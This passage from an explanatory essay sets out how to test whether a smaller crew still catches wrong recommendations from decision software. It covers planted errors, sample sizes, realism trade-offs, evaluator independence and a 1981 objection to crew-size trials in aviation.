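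The difference in the last two hours could be chance, since it depends on only 20 errors per crew. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, evaluators would need about 80 planted errors for each crew size. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100, or more than 270 shifts. These figures assume that the errors are independent trials. Evaluators should also test several crews, because one crew's results may reflect its members more than its size, but using several crews would raise the numbers further. Evaluators can therefore detect a large loss of oversight in a test of practical length, but they cannot prove that two crew sizes are equally good.

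Planting more errors would shorten the test but make it less realistic. People who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes soon distrust the software, while real operators may go for weeks without seeing one. Even four errors a shift may be too many, so both crews will probably perform better in the test than they would in service. Repeating the test after a year, and after major software updates, would show whether growing trust or fading skills had made the crew worse.

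The basic test would take 1,920 person-hours of the crews' time, or roughly one person's working year, plus the cost of evaluators and simulators. That is little compared with the consequences of removing the wrong posts from a whole fleet. The evaluators should not work for the supplier or for the office that expects the savings, and they should agree on the pass mark before they see any results. Setting the pass mark means judging how many wrong attacks or needless delays are acceptable in return for a smaller crew.

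McLucas and colleagues rejected a similar idea in 1981, when the unions wanted manufacturers to test each new aircraft with both two and three crew members. They argued that differences in training, personality and procedures would hide the effect of crew size. This objection is serious if the test relies on workload ratings or rare accidents, but less serious when each shift includes several planted errors and the same people can serve in crews of both sizes.

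The test would be harder to use for solo cruise, because a pilot on a quiet flight receives few recommendations, and planting more than one hidden fault per flight would be unrealistic. Eighty planted faults would require 80 long simulator flights with one pilot awake and 80 with two, far more than the European researchers ran.
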